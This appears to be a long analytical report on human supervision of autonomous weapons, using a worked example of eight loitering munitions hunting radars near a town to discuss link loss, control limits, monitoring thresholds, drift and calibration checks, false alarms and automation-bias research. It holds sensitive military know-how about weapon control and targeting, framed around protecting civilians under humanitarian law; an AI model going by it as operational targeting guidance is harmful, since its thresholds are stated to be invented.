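Armed forces are trying to move well beyond one operator per vehicle. An industry representative at a British demonstration told Janes that the ambition was "one to many". Defence Online (2025) reported a trial on Salisbury Plain in which a single operator in a crewed command vehicle controlled one drone and two ground vehicles. The purpose was reconnaissance, so a lapse of attention would have meant losing information and perhaps a vehicle.

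*Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) reports that on 13 January 2026, one operator in Florida directed three armed drones against three separate targets at the same time, using software from the company Auterion. The company called it a global first for this kind of lethal operation. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) adds that American service members carried out the test.

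The ratio of one to three matches the corrected fan-out in the example only by coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented. Three is also not an upper limit. Several years ago, British soldiers flew small drones in groups of four and six under a single pilot (DroneDJ, 2022).

Hitting three targets at once shows that one person can direct three weapons, but not that the same person could have stopped one of them. Stopping one is hardest when the strikes are simultaneous. With the times in the table above, the operator would get to the third munition after 24 seconds, by which time it would have hit. To test supervision, testers could drive an unexpected vehicle up to one of the targets during the dive, without telling the operator which one, and record how often the abort arrived in time. They could then add drones until the operator began to fail.

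There is also little combat experience with swarms. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, the British defence think-tank RUSI describes today's swarms as one operator running several platforms, and says nobody has used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

### When the link fails

Jamming can leave the operator completely unable to supervise the weapon, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that anyone planning to use an autonomous weapon against a capable enemy has to expect this. A plan is therefore incomplete if it is acceptable only while the radio works.

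A link can also become too slow to be useful long before it fails. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. In the example, pictures normally arrive two seconds late. If interference raises that delay to five seconds, the total is 18 seconds and the operator can no longer stop a dive, even though the screen still shows a moving picture. The crew should therefore treat the link as lost once pictures arrive more than four seconds late. It should also test the link in both directions, since a munition may keep sending pictures when it can no longer receive commands.

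Someone must decide in advance what the munitions will do if they lose contact with their supervisor. They could carry on attacking, circle without attacking until contact returns, fly to a safe area, or disarm themselves. Engineers can also build in fail-safes for other problems. The ICRC mentions deactivating a system when it malfunctions or meets an environment it doesn't recognise. Each of these responses can cause harm in some cases. A munition that circles will eventually run out of fuel, and one that disarms itself can still hurt people when it falls.

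A sensible rule for the eight munitions would be that none may begin a dive without a working link, and that any munition out of contact for more than a few minutes flies to the empty ground and disarms. The drawback is that the enemy can then defeat all eight with a jammer, which is much of the reason armed forces want weapons that keep going without a link. A commander who won't accept this risk has to find some other way to control what the munitions hit.

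### Limits in place of a supervisor

Boulanin and colleagues sort controls into three types. The first limits the weapon itself by setting what it may attack, where, for how long and with how much force, and when it must shut itself down. The second controls the environment to keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example with an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft or with barriers and warnings on land. The third is human–machine interaction, which includes live supervision and the training and displays that make it work.

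They expect nearly every use of an autonomous weapon to need all three, in proportions that depend on the circumstances. If one is weak, the others have to compensate, and the user must still have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in that particular place. They think supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, but only for weapons that attack objects, and only where the other controls already keep protected people and property out of danger. For weapons that attack people, they think some supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances.

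In the example, limits could partly replace the operator. The target type is already limited because the seeker responds only to emissions from certain radars. Limiting the number of attacks also helps. If the analyst knows of three radars, the commander can send three munitions instead of eight, so at most three strikes can go wrong.

Limiting the search area and the flight time gives a radar truck and a coach fewer chances to meet, but neither limit keeps the coach out. Suppose the commander removes the southernmost three kilometres from the search area, which shrinks it from 150 square kilometres to 105 and keeps the munitions away from the town. A coach travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses that strip in three minutes. If the commander also cuts the flight from two hours to 20 minutes, the coach can still drive 20 kilometres in that time, which is more than the length of the whole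 area.

Only a control on the environment would do that, and the unit can hardly close roads in territory the enemy holds. Such measures have a poor record even where armed forces control the ground. Boulanin and colleagues cite minefields, which armies fenced and marked with warning signs because no one could supervise a mine. The fences and signs did not protect civilians well enough, and most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

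If the commander expects jamming, and civilians use those roads, the munitions shouldn't attack on their own near this town. The commander could wait for the radars to move, use a weapon with a crew that can see the target, or leave the radars alone. If the same radars were on an uninhabited island, a short flight over a small area might give enough certainty with nobody watching. A ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea is similar, since the crew can restrict the gun to fast incoming objects and warn other traffic away. The crew may not have time to judge each shot, but they can still switch the gun off when a friendly aircraft approaches.

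### One standard or several

If the answer depends so much on the setting, a single standard of control for all weapons looks hard to defend. Amoroso and Tamburrini reach that conclusion in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, though they are much more hostile to autonomous weapons than Washington is. A strict uniform rule would ban defensive guns such as the Phalanx, whose lawfulness nobody had seriously questioned. A lax rule would permit too much, and their example is the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise control when they plan the attack. Control at that stage might be enough for a fixed target that the planners already know about, but it leaves the weapon unrestrained if civilians arrive afterwards.

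They propose a strict default with exceptions. They adapt a ladder of five levels from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

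Amoroso and Tamburrini propose level 1 or 2 as the default and rule out level 5. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Human approval would be enough for attacks on targets that people had already chosen during planning, and a human veto would be enough for purely defensive systems. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they favour keeping the strict default.

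They also doubt that limits on area and time can replace a person, unless the limits are so tight that a person is really choosing the target. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks meets that condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but a British Brimstone missile searching a designated box for something to hit does not. They add that an early version of the Brimstone, which could only work autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let people pick the target with a laser.

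Eight munitions searching 150 square kilometres for two hours clearly do not qualify as an exception under this standard. The operator would have to choose each radar to attack, perhaps from a list of matches. That seems right for loitering munitions, because they have time to wait for a person's decision and the requirement puts the attacker at relatively little disadvantage. The same requirement would seriously hamper a ship defending itself against missiles, and the proposal allows for that.

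Like the loop labels, the ladder's levels can overstate how much control an operator has. An operator who needs 15 seconds to veto a strike and has 12 is formally at level 4 but in practice at level 5. Boulanin and colleagues make the same point about levels 2 and 3, where a system could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if people merely rubber-stamp the machine's choice. The exceptions also depend on international agreement, which will probably be slow, judging by the Geneva talks. A force could adopt the strict default in its own orders without waiting for that agreement. It could apply the same test of whether the operator has enough time to act to every weapon, while allowing different arrangements for passing it.

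### The NDU scale

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) presents a newer American scale that matches five levels of autonomy to the kind of human involvement each requires. Both researchers are at the US National Defense University (NDU) but wrote in their own names. The last column applies their levels to the example.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do | In the example |
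|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Interpret and check the output | Software marks radar emissions on a map |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Question the assumptions and the model's logic | Software proposes which radar to attack first |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Intervene at fixed points and hold compulsory reviews | Munitions search and dive while the operator can abort |
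| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts alone within a defined mission | Build constraints and accountability into the design | Munitions keep attacking after jamming cuts the link |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Validate before use and set limits in doctrine | None of the eight does this |

The scale shows how the human task changes. Annett and Giordano state that at level 3 "passive monitoring is insufficient", so an operator who watches a screen with no fixed moments for a decision doesn't meet their standard. They also argue that the danger comes more from weaker human engagement than from autonomy itself. As the table shows, an enemy with a jammer can push a weapon from level 3 to level 4 in mid-flight, a possibility Annett and Giordano don't discuss. By then it is too late for the design work level 4 requires, so a unit that expects jamming has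 to prepare for level 4 from the outset.

The scale is much less helpful for deciding whether supervision is possible, because it contains no thresholds for time or workload. Annett and Giordano call for compulsory human checkpoints when an operation escalates, along with transparent outputs and logs that others can audit. But in the example, a ten-second checkpoint makes the abort too late. They would also adjust the level of autonomy to the situation, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. When a munition is diving at a radar beside a coach, the risk is high and time is short, and the scale provides no way to decide which should prevail.

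## What to watch in the machine and around it

A supervisor who has time to stop an attack also needs to know what would justify stopping it. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, describes the task as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of breaking IHL. They need enough information about the weapon, its targets and the environment, and enough power to change what the weapon does.

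A reading belongs in the monitoring plan only if a change in it would change what somebody does. A munition's battery level qualifies because a munition low on power may not reach the empty ground where it is supposed to come down.

### Writing the plan

The commander's staff can write the plan before launch in four steps:

1. List the facts on which the commander's approval depends, such as "the roads are nearly empty" or "the camera works in this light".
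2. For each fact, find a reading that would show it was no longer true, and name the person or sensor that supplies it.
3. Set the value at which the crew must act.
4. Attach one action to that value.

Four actions cover most cases. The crew can continue, or it can narrow the limits, for example by shrinking the search area or requiring approval for each dive. It can also pause, which leaves the munitions circling without attacking, or abort, which means breaking off a dive or ending a munition's flight.

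The plan also needs a rule for missing readings. If the weather report doesn't arrive, the crew should act as if the weather were bad, because otherwise they would treat a missing report like a report of good weather.

### Signs in the machine

The operator needs to know whether each munition attacks on its own or waits for approval. That information should come from the munition, not from the ground station's record of the last command, because the command may never have arrived.

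A munition's self-checks can miss sensor faults and position errors. A camera with ice on its lens may pass its own electrical test and go on sending pictures. Comparing its picture with another munition's view of the same ground is a better test. A munition that navigates by satellite can report that it is inside the search area when an enemy is feeding it false signals. That position can be checked against a second estimate, worked out from the munition's own accelerations and turns, which will drift but doesn't depend on those signals.

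The software version, including the seeker's library of emissions, should match the one that testers approved. This check is enough for a simple munition, but it may not be for decision-support software. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that many assume a system stays the same until somebody declares a change. That assumption fails for AI agents that keep a memory. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next and hands over its own inferences mixed with real observations, and the new officer can't tell which are which. Nobody repeats the tests, because the version number hasn't changed.

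One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as certified, feed it a sample of live inputs, and compare its outputs with those of the system in service. The staff would first have to measure how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed, since such systems can give different outputs for the same input. The method is not yet established.

### Tested operating conditions

Engineers call the range of conditions they designed a system for its operational design domain, a term from driverless cars. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside this domain. For the munitions, the domain might include certain radar types, altitudes, terrain, and levels of light and visibility.

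A crew needs accuracy figures for each condition it might meet, because an average can hide the conditions in which a machine fails. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes an operator who is told that her machine is 90% accurate. The 10% of tests it failed could include every test in poor visibility. The machine would then be useless on a foggy morning, even though the 90% figure is correct.

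A written domain can also include conditions that nobody can check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They defined its domain by distance, flight angles, a fully visible runway and clear daylight. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set fell within the distance and angle limits. Their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles, because the images came with no weather data. A unit with the same gap has to get weather data from another source or acknowledge that it isn't monitoring the weather.

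War also makes the domain harder to define. Richard and colleagues point out that road types, speeds and weather are fairly easy to state in advance, while an enemy tries to create conditions the testers didn't think of.

### Signs in the surroundings

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system and of its surroundings as separate ways for a controller to lose awareness. An operator can understand the system without knowing what is happening around it, or the reverse. The surroundings to watch include civilians and protected sites, friendly forces, the target's status, weather, jamming and decoys.

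Each item also has an age, counted from when somebody observed it and not from when the report arrived. The age matters in proportion to how fast the thing can move:

clear distance = speed × (age of the picture + time until impact)

A coach at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres a second. If the picture of the road is 10 seconds old and the weapon's dive takes 20 seconds, the coach could travel 500 metres between the observation and the impact. If the blast can hurt people 100 metres away, the road has to be clear within 600 metres of the target. A hospital doesn't move, so a map from that morning may be recent enough. Software that ranks targets has the same problem on a larger scale, because its records can be weeks old.

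### Why the system's own sensors are not enough

A munition's camera points at its target, so it may show a coach behind the target truck but won't show a second coach approaching round a bend. A much more serious weakness is that a single fault can affect both the attack and the check on it. If glare makes the seeker mistake a lorry for a radar truck, an operator looking through the same camera sees the same glare.

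Some systems also select what to observe. In Richard and colleagues' scenario about ships at sea, the software that maintains the picture also selects which platforms to query, based on where it estimates the picture is incomplete. If that estimate is wrong, the gap remains and the display does not show it.

Independent observation helps when it differs in viewpoint or physical principle. Suppose the unit also flies a small observation drone over the roads, with its own crew member watching. The drone can show vehicles that are still a kilometre away. An electronic-warfare team on the ground can take a bearing on a radar signal and check whether it comes from where the munition places it. Dario and colleagues' experiment shows how two sources can make up for each other's gaps. When they added artificial fog and noise to the pictures, the aircraft's position data stayed normal, so a monitor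 based on position couldn't detect the problem. But a monitor that uses only the picture can't be relied on to show that the aircraft is off course.

Adding checks doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but two that rely on the same satellite signal or the same old map may still miss nearly 10%.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

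Some of the watching can be automatic. Dario and colleagues tested a simple way to flag pictures unlike those in the training data:

1. For every training picture, measure the brightness, the colour saturation, the amount of disorder (entropy) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a curve to each of the four measurements.
3. Mark the most extreme values of each as out of bounds, for example the outer 1%.
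4. In flight, take the same measurements from each new picture, and flag it if any one of them is out of bounds.

The runway detector was wrong on 202 of every 1,000 ordinary test pictures. This monitor caught 41 of those errors and also rejected 150 pictures the detector got right. In the thickest artificial fog, it caught nearly all the errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of the pictures, which would in effect rule out flying in fog. Under a medium level of distortion resembling frosted glass, the detector's errors rose to 386 per 1,000 and the monitor caught only 60 of them, probably because the distortion left the four measurements close to normal.

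The method also doesn't measure what is in the picture. A coach on a sunny day has ordinary brightness and edges, so it would raise no alarm.

More elaborate detectors use the model's internal features, which are the numerical description it forms of a picture before giving an answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment will fix a flaw in this approach. They trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped. Larger models and extra training examples didn't remove the problem. By the same reasoning, a seeker trained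 to tell radar trucks from tanks may never have learned what separates a radar truck from a coach.

These detectors are useful for noticing a fogged lens or a loss of light, but nobody should rely on them to protect the people in the coach.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in what the system encounters, and it shows up in groups of observations more clearly than in single ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) sets the problem out as a comparison between a recent window of data and a reference set, with the starting assumption that both come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to make the comparison:

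1. Save a measurement, such as signal strength, from each of a large number of approved test runs.
2. In service, collect the latest N values of the same measurement.
3. For every possible value x, find the share of each set that lies at or below x, and take the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√N, a limit that unchanged data would cross about one time in 20.

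The gap has to reach about 34 percentage points to trigger the test with 16 observations, but only about 17 with 64. A larger window therefore picks up smaller changes but takes longer to fill.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested this and several related methods on aerial pictures, with drones in mind. When they trained a model on one collection and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 pictures, though one method did well even with 16 and another needed far more. Detectors that judge one picture at a time took under four milliseconds per picture, but when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

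Their timings leave out the wait for the window to fill, which is the main difficulty for the eight munitions. Eight munitions might find a handful of radars in two hours, so a window of 64 matches would never fill. Camera pictures arrive faster, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, and the test assumes they are not. A headquarters that processes 1,000 proposed targets a day would fill the window in about an hour and a half. Drift tests therefore suit target-selection software, or a whole stock of munitions over many missions, better than a single flight.

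A drift alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters, and some dangerous changes never trigger one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates changes in the inputs from concept drift, where the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed. Decoys can cause concept drift. If the enemy mounts cheap transmitters on old lorries, the seeker receives exactly the signals it received in testing, so a test on those signals won't detect the decoys and somebody has to look at the lorries themselves.

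### Checking stated confidence

Many systems attach a confidence score to each match. Whether a score of 95% means that 95% of such matches are right is a question of calibration, and testers can answer it by counting:

1. Collect matches whose true identity somebody has confirmed independently.
2. Sort them into groups by stated confidence.
3. In each group, compare the average stated confidence with the share that was right.
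4. Average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose trials produce 400 matches that testers have checked. In 300 of them, the average stated confidence is 95%, and 270 (90%) are right. In the other 100, the average stated confidence is 70%, and 50 (50%) are right. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75 percentage points. The crew should read "95%" as 90% and "70%" as 50%, and the testers should repeat the comparison for each kind of weather and terrain.

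People often set a cut-off on the score without doing any of this. Dario and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.695 for their runway detector because it gave the best balance between false detections and missed runways. With that setting, 86.9% of the runways it reported were correct. Moving the cut-off changes the balance between the two errors, but it would be a mistake to read the cut-off as a probability.

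A model's confidence is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, where the crew needs it most. One detector that Almansour and Tonguz tried judged each picture separately, using only the model's confidence in its top answer. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, it had to wrongly flag 83% of the familiar ones.

Combat also offers few chances to confirm whether a system was right. Brookings describes a vision system that picks the wrong building for an air strike, but enemy fighters happen to be in that one too. The mission succeeds, so anyone who calibrates against mission success will record the error as a correct match.

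Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help a supervisor find a system's errors. If a system selects 1,000 targets, states 99% confidence in each, and is wrong about 10, it is perfectly calibrated, but the 10 errors have the same score as the 990 correct selections.

### How many alarms are real

If that system had an alarm that caught 90% of wrong targets and flagged 5% of right ones, it would flag 9 of the 10 wrong targets and about 50 of the 990 right ones. Only about 15% of those 59 or so alarms would be real, even though the alarm's rates make it seem accurate.

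Most alarms are false because right targets outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so a monitor that flags even a small share of the right ones raises more false alarms than true ones. Real monitors have the same problem at far higher error rates. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors together on a detector that made 202 errors in every 1,000 pictures. The monitors caught 97 of those errors but also rejected 311 pictures on which the detector was right, so about 24% of the rejections were justified. The researchers concluded that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

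Suppose a headquarters handles the 1,000 targets in one day, and an analyst needs 10 minutes to check each alarm. The strict and sensitive settings below are invented to show how the threshold changes the result.

| Setting | Wrong targets caught | Right targets flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 70%, flags 1% | 7 | 10 | 41% | 2.8 hours |
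| Middle: catches 90%, flags 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 9.8 hours |
| Sensitive: catches 99%, flags 20% | 9.9 | 198 | 5% | 35 hours |

If analysts stay below the 70% workload limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one desk staffed round the clock gives 16.8 hours of checking a day, which is enough for the middle setting. The sensitive setting needs three desks and catches roughly one more wrong target a day than the middle setting. The strict setting takes seven fewer hours of work than the middle setting but lets two more wrong targets through. The commander should set this threshold, rather than an engineer trying to reduce nuisance alarms, because it determines how many wrong targets are accepted.

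A second check can help considerably. If an independent source examines only the flagged targets, with the same 90% and 5% rates, it confirms the alarms on about 8 wrong targets and 2 or 3 right ones, so about 77% of the remaining alarms are real. But one more wrong target is missed, and the gain disappears if the second source shares the first one's fault. Staff also have to keep checking carefully when five alarms in six are false, which people find difficult.

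With eight munitions and the same rates, eight matches would produce only 0.4 false alarms on average, and each would just make a munition circle longer. The unit can therefore use the sensitive setting and an automatic pause, but it shouldn't run the check on every picture. Eight munitions each taking one picture a second would produce 57,600 pictures in two hours, and the 15% false-rejection rate of Dario and colleagues' simple monitor would turn that into 8,640 false alarms. The software should run the check when the seeker finds a match, and require several flagged pictures before it alerts anyone.

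### The plan for the eight munitions

All the thresholds below are invented. If no threshold is crossed, the crew continues. If two are crossed and require different actions, the crew takes the more restrictive one.

| Sign | Source | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Munition's own report | Differs from the ordered setting | Pause; abort if it doesn't switch back within 30 seconds |
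| Sensor health | Self-test; another munition's picture of the same ground | Test fails or pictures disagree | Abort |
| Position | Satellite fix and motion-based estimate | More than 300 m apart | Pause |
| Links | Time stamps on pictures; a test command every 30 seconds | Pictures over 4 seconds late, or no reply | Munition pauses by itself; after 5 minutes it flies to the empty ground and disarms |
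| Confidence | Seeker's score, corrected from trials | Below 95% | Narrow: dive only with approval |
| Software and library version | Check before launch | Differs from the tested version | Abort the launch |
| Tested conditions | Altitude and light readings; unfamiliar-input monitor | Outside the written range, or 3 of 5 pictures flagged | Pause |
| Civilians | Observation drone; munition's camera | Moving vehicle within 600 m of the target, or anyone within 100 m | Abort the dive |
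| Protected sites | That morning's map; observation drone | Target within 300 m of one | Abort the dive |
| Friendly forces | Position reports from neighbouring units | Within 2 km of the search area | Pause |
| Target status | Observation drone; electronic-warfare team | Truck already wrecked, or crew surrendering | Abort the dive |
| Weather | Weather station; observation drone | Visibility below 3 km | Pause; resume above 4 km |
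| Jamming | Electronic-warfare team | Interference for more than 30 seconds | Narrow: close the southern 3 km and require approval |
| Decoys | Camera picture compared with the signal | One confirmed decoy | Narrow: dive only with approval |
| Age of information | Time stamp on each item | Over 10 seconds for roads, 2 minutes for friendly forces, 1 day for the map | Treat as missing and pause |

One operator can't watch all of this. The observation drone needs its own crew member, and the electronic-warfare team must be able to reach the operator directly.

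### When the approval lapses

Most of these thresholds apply to a single dive or a single munition. The commander's approval covers the whole area for two hours, and it rests on a judgement about every strike that might happen there. If the facts behind that judgement change, aborting dives one by one is no longer enough.

Suppose the commander approved the attack based on an estimate of five civilian vehicles an hour on the roads. Fifty minutes after launch, people begin driving north out of the town. The operator could keep following the table, aborting whenever a car came near a radar. But the commander never weighed the risk of attacking along an evacuation route, and the operator is now relying on catching every car.

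The staff can set the lapsing point in advance. At the estimated five vehicles an hour, an average of 1.25 should pass every 15 minutes. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance of six or more in that time is about 1 in 540. So if six pass, the estimate is almost certainly wrong or a convoy has come through, and the commander should know either way. All eight munitions then pause, and none may attack until the commander has reassessed the situation.

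Other changes should void the approval too. If there were several decoys, the seeker's matches would no longer identify radars. Fog across the whole area would put every munition outside its tested conditions. The military advantage can also disappear. If the unit is attacking the radars to clear the way for an air raid, and headquarters cancels the raid, the harm the commander accepted may now be excessive. No sensor near the town could detect the cancellation, so the plan has to include headquarters as a source of information.

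Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and a named owner for test evidence that can go out of date. A mission approval also needs both, set out in writing before launch. This makes the rule on lost links more important, because a munition that kept attacking while out of contact could be acting on an approval the commander had already withdrawn.

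## Keeping the human supervisor effective

Most of the 15 lines in the monitoring plan for the eight munitions depend on a person noticing something, but for most of the two hours there will be nothing to notice. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves.

### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more contacts the longer they were on watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Servicemen watched a blank clock face whose pointer jumped once a second. About a dozen times in each half-hour it made a double jump, and the men had to press a key when they saw one. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more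 in each half-hour after that.

Most of the decline came early. In the earlier example, one munition turns towards a radar seventy minutes after launch. An operator who had been watching since launch would by then be well past their most effective half-hour.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Target-selection software that gets 10 targets in 1,000 wrong produces errors at that same rate of one in a hundred.

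Both experiments used dull tasks, and a wartime ground station is usually busier, but the same pattern appears when people work with decision aids. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is partly sensible, because someone who has checked 500 correct matches has learned that checking almost never changes anything, though the next match may still be wrong.

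Skills also fade, some more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument, and those tasks are closer to a weapon supervisor's job than steering is. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a worry about "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard judgements to software lose the ability to make them, though this effect has so far been argued for more than measured.

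### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. An operator reaches the first level by seeing a coach on the screen, the second by realising that it is within the munition's blast distance, and the third by judging that it will still be there in 15 seconds because the road ahead is blocked.

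Automation can help with the first level, perception, and weaken the other two. If software draws a box round every vehicle, the operator perceives more of them but no longer has to work out how they are moving. The operator then has less understanding of the scene to rely on when the software fails.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As machines did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell somewhat, but people became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. Because the experiments used many different tasks, they show the direction of the effect but don't provide an error rate for a ground station.

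For the eight munitions, software that marks radar emissions on a map stays on the safer side of that boundary. A munition that chooses which radar to attack and dives at it has crossed the boundary, and the operator has to correct a failing attack when he or she is least prepared. According to the National Academies, people function more effectively when they are highly engaged.

### Following bad advice

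Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong recommendation. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied errors of commission in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

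When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot's human-like manner made little difference, since 65.1% of people still switched when a plain machine gave its answer in a text box.

These participants had good reason to be unsure. Their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 on a scale of 100, nobody told them whether they had been right, and they couldn't discover that the advice was random. Those who kept their first answer when the advice contradicted it had been noticeably more confident to begin with. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who can't check a machine's answer, but weaker evidence about an operator with a clear picture of a coach.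 Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with trained personnel.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after the algorithm's advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew a little, and fell to 16% among those who knew the most.

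The researchers attribute this to the overconfidence that a little knowledge can produce. The differences are modest, though, and switching is only a rough measure of bias because some of the advice was correct.

### Tests with cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the algorithm's advice was correct, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

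Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in bias remained after the researchers allowed for this difference in skill. They suspect that military training explains the gap in bias but say they can't prove it, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure appears to overstate algorithm aversion by a good deal. The researchers say they kept only trials where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy trials each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 trials before any exclusions, and the analysis contains 516. The count therefore appears to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

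*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment on decisions closer to the moment of firing. Trainee officers watched film clips in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier and produced a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips carried labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. In 2024, 54 trainees watched clear clips and another 27 watched blurred ones. The labels had no significant effect in either round.

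With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Trainees' own misjudgments of what they saw caused more trouble than the labels did. In the clear clips, when a figure in military clothing had a wrong label, trainees had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly if he carried a rifle and 32% if he carried an oddly shaped camera. Trainees were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor test of whether supervision is working.

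The largest study of military personnel points away from automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. He adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

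The lower rate of approval seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines, but it doesn't show that they were good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A person who rejected one in five machine recommendations at random would be averse to the machine but useless as a check on it.

Other work measures attitudes. For example, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed US officers about what shapes their trust in AI, which is quite different from what they would do at a console.

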